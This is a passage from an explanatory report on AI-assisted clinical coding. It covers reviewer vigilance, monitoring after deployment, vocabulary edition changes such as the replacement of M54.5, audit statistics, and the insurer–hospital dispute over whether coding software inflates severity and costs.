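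A direct test would put known errors in the suggestions for a set of test records and include a group of people who see no suggestions. Researchers could then count how often reviewers keep a wrong code, reject a right one or overlook a missing one, and how often people make the same mistakes unaided. Repeating the test after several months would help show whether reviewers become less watchful once they are used to software that is usually right.

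Levy and colleagues suggest ways to keep reviewers alert, though they did not test them. The software could highlight a mention without choosing a concept, so the reviewer has to think of one. One person could code without suggestions, and a second could then add anything that only the software had found. The software could also insert a few deliberate errors and tell reviewers when they accept one. A hospital that tries this on real records has to make sure the software removes every planted code before saving the record.

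## Monitoring the system after it goes into use

The trials of human review tested fixed versions of a system for a short time. A hospital may run one for years, while the vocabulary, the language model and the notes the system processes all change. Any of these changes can make the codes worse without producing an error message.

| Change | How it usually shows | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
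| New vocabulary release | Some codes appear or disappear overnight, or insurers reject them | Which edition each program holds |
| New model version | Codes shift in every department on the day of the switch | Old and new answers for the same notes |
| New note template | Codes shift in the departments that use the template | Whether the software still finds the diagnoses |
| Another hospital | Accuracy is low there from the first day | Local headings, abbreviations and codes |
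| Payment rules | Codes that affect payment slowly rise or fall | Whether tests and treatments changed too |

The form of a note can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. The three older classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested had F1 scores above 50% on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, the kind of text they were trained on. On short texts made up entirely of official ICD-10-CM descriptions, they scored between 4.0% and 11.7%, even though the texts spelled out every diagnosis and every code described was in the training records. A new template will rarely change notes that much, but a new hospital can still lower accuracy. In the Taiwanese trial, the best model's F1 was 0.14 lower at the second hospital.

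### How often the vocabularies change

The November 2026 version of SNOMED CT's monthly international edition came out on 30 October (National Library of Medicine, 2026). The US edition comes out twice a year and lags behind it. The September 2026 US release has 286 new American concepts and takes its international content from the July edition (National Library of Medicine, *SNOMED CT United States Edition*, 2026). A concept that first appeared in the August international edition will therefore not reach American hospitals until March 2027.

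SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) shows that a single monthly release can affect a mapping system in several ways. In that month's map to WHO's ICD-10, the editors added 84 concepts, changed 58 and retired 54. They also withdrew eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure without naming replacements, so software cannot replace them automatically. After reviewing more than 100 concepts that involve alcohol, they put "ethanol" in the full names and kept "alcohol" as the preferred term. A search that matches only full names could now rank these concepts lower for a note that mentions alcohol.

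Changes to the hierarchy are easier to miss. SNOMED International is restructuring the concepts beneath "Epileptic seizure", so a search for that concept and everything under it may return different patients even if nobody has edited their records. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* lists some changes in advance, including a revision of neuroendocrine tumours planned for December 2026. The maximum length of a name has also risen from 255 to 4,096 characters. The first longer names should reach the US edition in March 2027, and software with a fixed field length may cut them off.

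The main update to ICD-10-CM comes each October. The edition now in force adds 190 codes, deletes 30 and revises four, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. One of the new codes, Z86.17, records a past infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Changes can also come in April, as CDC's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries 2022 Addenda April Update* (2022) shows.

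CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) states that the discharge date determines which edition applies to a hospital stay. A patient admitted on 28 September 2026 and discharged on 2 October needs codes from the new edition. CMS also tells the contractors that process Medicare claims to review, update and test all their own checks that contain ICD codes. Hospitals could do the same and have time for it, since Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) reported the new list on 17 June, more than three months before it took effect.

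### When a version mismatch looks like a model error

M54.50 is a real ICD-10-CM code, but Cohen and colleagues give it as an example of a wrong code that a language model invented, because the reference code was M54.5. M54.5 was the code for low back pain until 1 October 2021, when three codes replaced it: M54.50 for unspecified low back pain, M54.51 for pain arising from the vertebrae and M54.59 for other low back pain (AAPM&R's *Low Back Pain Diagnosis Coding Update* (2022)). The American physical therapists' association, APTA (2021), gives the same date. AAPC, which trains and certifies coders, notes that "lumbago NOS" moved from M54.5 to M54.50 and refers readers to the CDC's official addenda for the 2022 edition.

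| Date of visit | Code for unspecified low back pain | Code that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2021 | M54.5 | M54.50, which did not exist yet |
| 1 October 2021 or later | M54.50 | M54.5, which is now only a heading |

Cohen and colleagues wrote the test texts from the 2025 descriptions. By 2025, an insurer would have accepted the model's code and rejected the reference code, which may have come from an older list or from one that included headings. The model's F1 on this test was only about 44%, and it is unclear how many of its other answers were also marked wrong because the reference code was invalid. Checking every reference code against the 2025 edition would show this.

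A hospital can choose the wrong model if its test set contains outdated codes. Suppose the set has 400 codes from 2020, including 20 instances of M54.5, the old code for low back pain. The old model gets 340 right, or 85%. A new model gives the same answers except that it writes M54.50 for low back pain, so it gets 320 right, or 80%. The hospital might reject the new model because of this five-point drop, although it would do better on current patients. If the hospital kept the old model, insurers would return claims that used M54.5.

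Software can check both the model's code and the reference code against the edition in force on the date of the visit or discharge. If only the reference code fails, the test set is out of date. If only the model's code fails, the model has made a real error, but letting it search the right edition is probably a cheaper fix than using a better model.

### Testing again after each update

A hospital can compare two versions of the system before switching by testing both on a fixed set of notes that experts have coded. It is best to change one thing at a time, because if a new model and a new SNOMED CT edition are introduced together, the hospital can't tell which one changed the score.

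When the system is updated, comparing overall scores can miss new errors. Suppose the old version gets 880 of 1,000 codes right and the new one 885. The new version might have corrected 45 codes and introduced errors in 40 that used to be right. Someone should read all 85, since a net gain of five codes would not make up for several missed cancers among the 40. Running the old version twice on the same notes helps show how much its answers vary by chance. If 30 answers change between those two runs, a similar number of the 85 changes may be random.

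The fixed set goes out of date as well. A set from 2025 cannot test Z86.17, so the hospital needs to add notes each October and recode old ones where the rules have changed. If an outside company runs the language model, the contract should require the company to give notice before replacing the model and to allow enough time to test the replacement.

### Auditing new notes

Notes written after the test set was collected may use a new template or describe new diseases, so the hospital also needs experts to regularly code a random sample of recent records in the same way as the original reference standard.

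Small samples detect only large changes. If 90% of the codes are right, a monthly sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Comparing two months is harder, because both figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, the hospital would need to check about 690 codes in each period. A small hospital could combine several months, though it would then detect a fall later.

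Counting codes costs much less, and software can do it every day. If a hospital normally records a diagnosis 200 times a month, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 158 and 242, which is within three standard deviations of 200 (the standard deviation is roughly the square root of 200). A count of 300 is worth investigating. The limits need to be this wide because a hospital uses many codes, and with limits of two standard deviations, about 50 of every 1,000 common codes would raise a false alarm each month.

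Some changes in the counts are harmless. Influenza rises every winter, so it makes more sense to compare January with the previous January than with July. When three new codes replaced M54.5 in October 2021, its count would have fallen to almost nothing while theirs rose. Adding the four counts together would have shown whether back pain itself had changed. Counts also can't reveal errors that were there from the start or errors that cancel out, such as 20 false cases of diabetes alongside 20 missed ones.

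### A daily check in Korea

Rules can check for particular errors between audits. Shin and Hwang (2026) describe a system without a language model that runs daily at an 820-bed Korean hospital. Korea's claims agency accepts certain diagnoses, such as acute kidney injury and malnutrition, using its own criteria, which differ from the national coding guidelines. The hospital learns of a rejected claim only 9 to 18 months after the patient leaves, and by then coders may have repeated the same error for a year.

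Each night, the system compares the diagnoses with data such as test results, and each morning it emails the coders a list of doubtful cases. It stores the agency's criteria as 96 rules in a separate table, so staff can change a rule without rewriting the software. From July 2025 to June 2026, it checked 17,138 diagnoses or stays and flagged 576, and coders confirmed 50 errors.

| Type of check | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
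|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the condition was present on admission | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Stays with unusual costs | 134 | 17 | 12.7% |
| Diagnoses that the agency often rejects | 360 | 13 | 3.6% |
| All | 576 | 50 | 8.7% |

More than nine in ten flags were false alarms, but coders spent only an estimated 1 to 1.5 hours a week on them. That is roughly 1 to 1.5 hours per confirmed error, which seems reasonable if each error could lose the hospital a claim. The third group looks the least worthwhile, though a flag there can still be useful when the code is right, because the hospital can then document the diagnosis thoroughly before the agency sees it.

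The 50 errors that the system found are not enough to measure how accurate the coding was, because Shin and Hwang report no review of the 16,562 cases that it passed. Reviewing a random sample of 300 of these would have helped to estimate how many errors it missed. Even if the sample contained no errors, the true error rate among the passed cases could be as high as about 1%, or some 166 missed errors, more than three times as many as the system found.

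### Correcting codes that are already stored

A code that was correct at the time of a visit should stay in the record of that visit, even after a new edition replaces it. M54.5, for example, was correct for a visit in 2020. The hospital can add a newer code beside it for research or current problem lists. M54.5 alone doesn't show whether the pain came from the vertebrae, so a program that converts every M54.5 to M54.50 may miss that detail when the note contains it.

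Codes that were wrong from the start need correcting. If a new model version turns out to confuse two diseases, the hospital can use the stored version number to find every code that version assigned, then correct the errors that affect treatment first. The old entry should stay visible, marked as an error, with the date and reason for the change, because a doctor may have acted on it.

The correction then has to reach everyone who received the code. A false diagnosis of diabetes may already be on a disease register, in a letter to another hospital and on an insurance claim. Deleting it from the main record would leave those copies in place, and the diagnosis could later return to the record from one of them.

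### When extra codes bring extra money

Payment can change the codes even when the vocabulary and the model stay the same. The share of Swedish hospital stays in groups with complications rose between 2008 and 2011, before hospitals had large language models. Payment can also have the opposite effect. According to Shin and Hwang, repeated rejections make Korean coders cautious, so they record less severe illness than patients have.

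*AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity* (Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo) compared human coders with Solventum's software on 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège, Belgium, in 2025. The two sets of codes led to the same DRG in 10,312 stays, or 56%. The software gave a higher severity of illness in 2,563 stays, and 25 professional coders who checked its diagnoses found that many were clinically valid. The researchers conclude that people miss diagnoses and that the software is unreliable on its own.

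They estimate that the added diagnoses would raise the hospital's "justified" capacity, which affects its funding, by 15%, or 7.67 beds. The 15% probably does not refer to the whole hospital. If the average stay of 5.79 days applies to all 18,515 stays, those stays would fill about 294 beds, and 7.67 is less than 3% of that.

A more important limitation is that Heirman and colleagues describe checks only on stays where the software found more severe illness. If the coders had also looked for unsupported human codes in stays where the software found less severe illness, some of the gain might have disappeared. The study's summary also reports that "many" diagnoses were valid but doesn't give the share, so it is good evidence that coders miss real diagnoses but weak evidence about how often the software adds false ones.

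American insurers see the same kind of increase as a problem. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, estimated that a rise in patients recorded as medically complex had added $942 million to its members' costs from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the analysis, which links about $650 million of that total to secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid groups. Some of these diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which software easily finds. The association saw no matching change in the care that patients received.

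The association had made a similar argument in March. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* estimated $22 million in extra costs for maternity admissions. The clearest figures are in Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, which compares diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss with blood transfusions:

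| Hospitals | Anaemia, 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rise in diagnoses | 3% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Others | 5% | 7% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

In the first group, diagnoses rose fivefold but transfusions hardly rose. These hospitals began with a lower rate of diagnosis than the others, so part of the rise could be catching up, but they ended at more than twice the others' rate. Many women with anaemia after childbirth do not need a transfusion, though, so iron prescriptions might have been a fairer comparison. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that documentation specialists often record this kind of anaemia when they review maternity cases, and that not all hospitals ask them to review these cases. A hospital that started such reviews in 2023 could show the same jump without using any AI.

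The link to AI is the weakest part of the insurers' case because insurance claims do not normally show which software a hospital used. The March report infers the link because the rise fits technology companies' announcements and hospital surveys. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* says only that about $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied" to AI coding, including $663 million for inpatients. According to HFMA (2026), those figures cover April 2022 to March 2025, which overlaps with the period of the $942 million estimate, so they should not be added to it.

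The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated, attributes the rise partly to older and sicker patients, and notes that hospitals are legally required to code correctly. The association later told reporters that the $942 million analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that sell billing software blame the payment system.

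An ageing population would explain a gradual rise at most hospitals better than a steep rise at a few. Razia Hashmi, the insurers' vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Hashmi thought upcoding, meaning coding patients as sicker than the record supports, was more likely, but accepted that there "may be an element of correct coding". The insurers, like everyone else in this dispute, have money at stake.

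Both sides could be partly right. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients have anaemia that should be coded:

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly coded | 60 | 110 |
| Coded without enough support | 5 | 45 |
| Total coded | 65 | 155 |
| Missed | 60 | 10 |

The total rises from 65 to 155. Of the 90 additional diagnoses, 50 are real ones that coders used to miss and 40 are unsupported. The hospital now misses far fewer cases, but the insurer pays for nine times as many unsupported ones. Claims data would show only the two totals.

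Some cases are hard to put in either group. For example, a patient may have a slightly low blood count that nobody treats. American coders can't code anaemia without a clinician's statement, but software can detect the result and prompt the doctor to write one. The diagnosis is then true and documented, though it made no difference to the patient's care.

To separate these cases, independent coders would have to read the records behind a random sample of the added codes and judge whether the patient had the condition, whether a clinician documented it and whether it affected care. They should also check a sample of the existing codes. Software that searches only for missing diagnoses can only raise the total, so a hospital that wants accurate records should also have it search for unsupported diagnoses.
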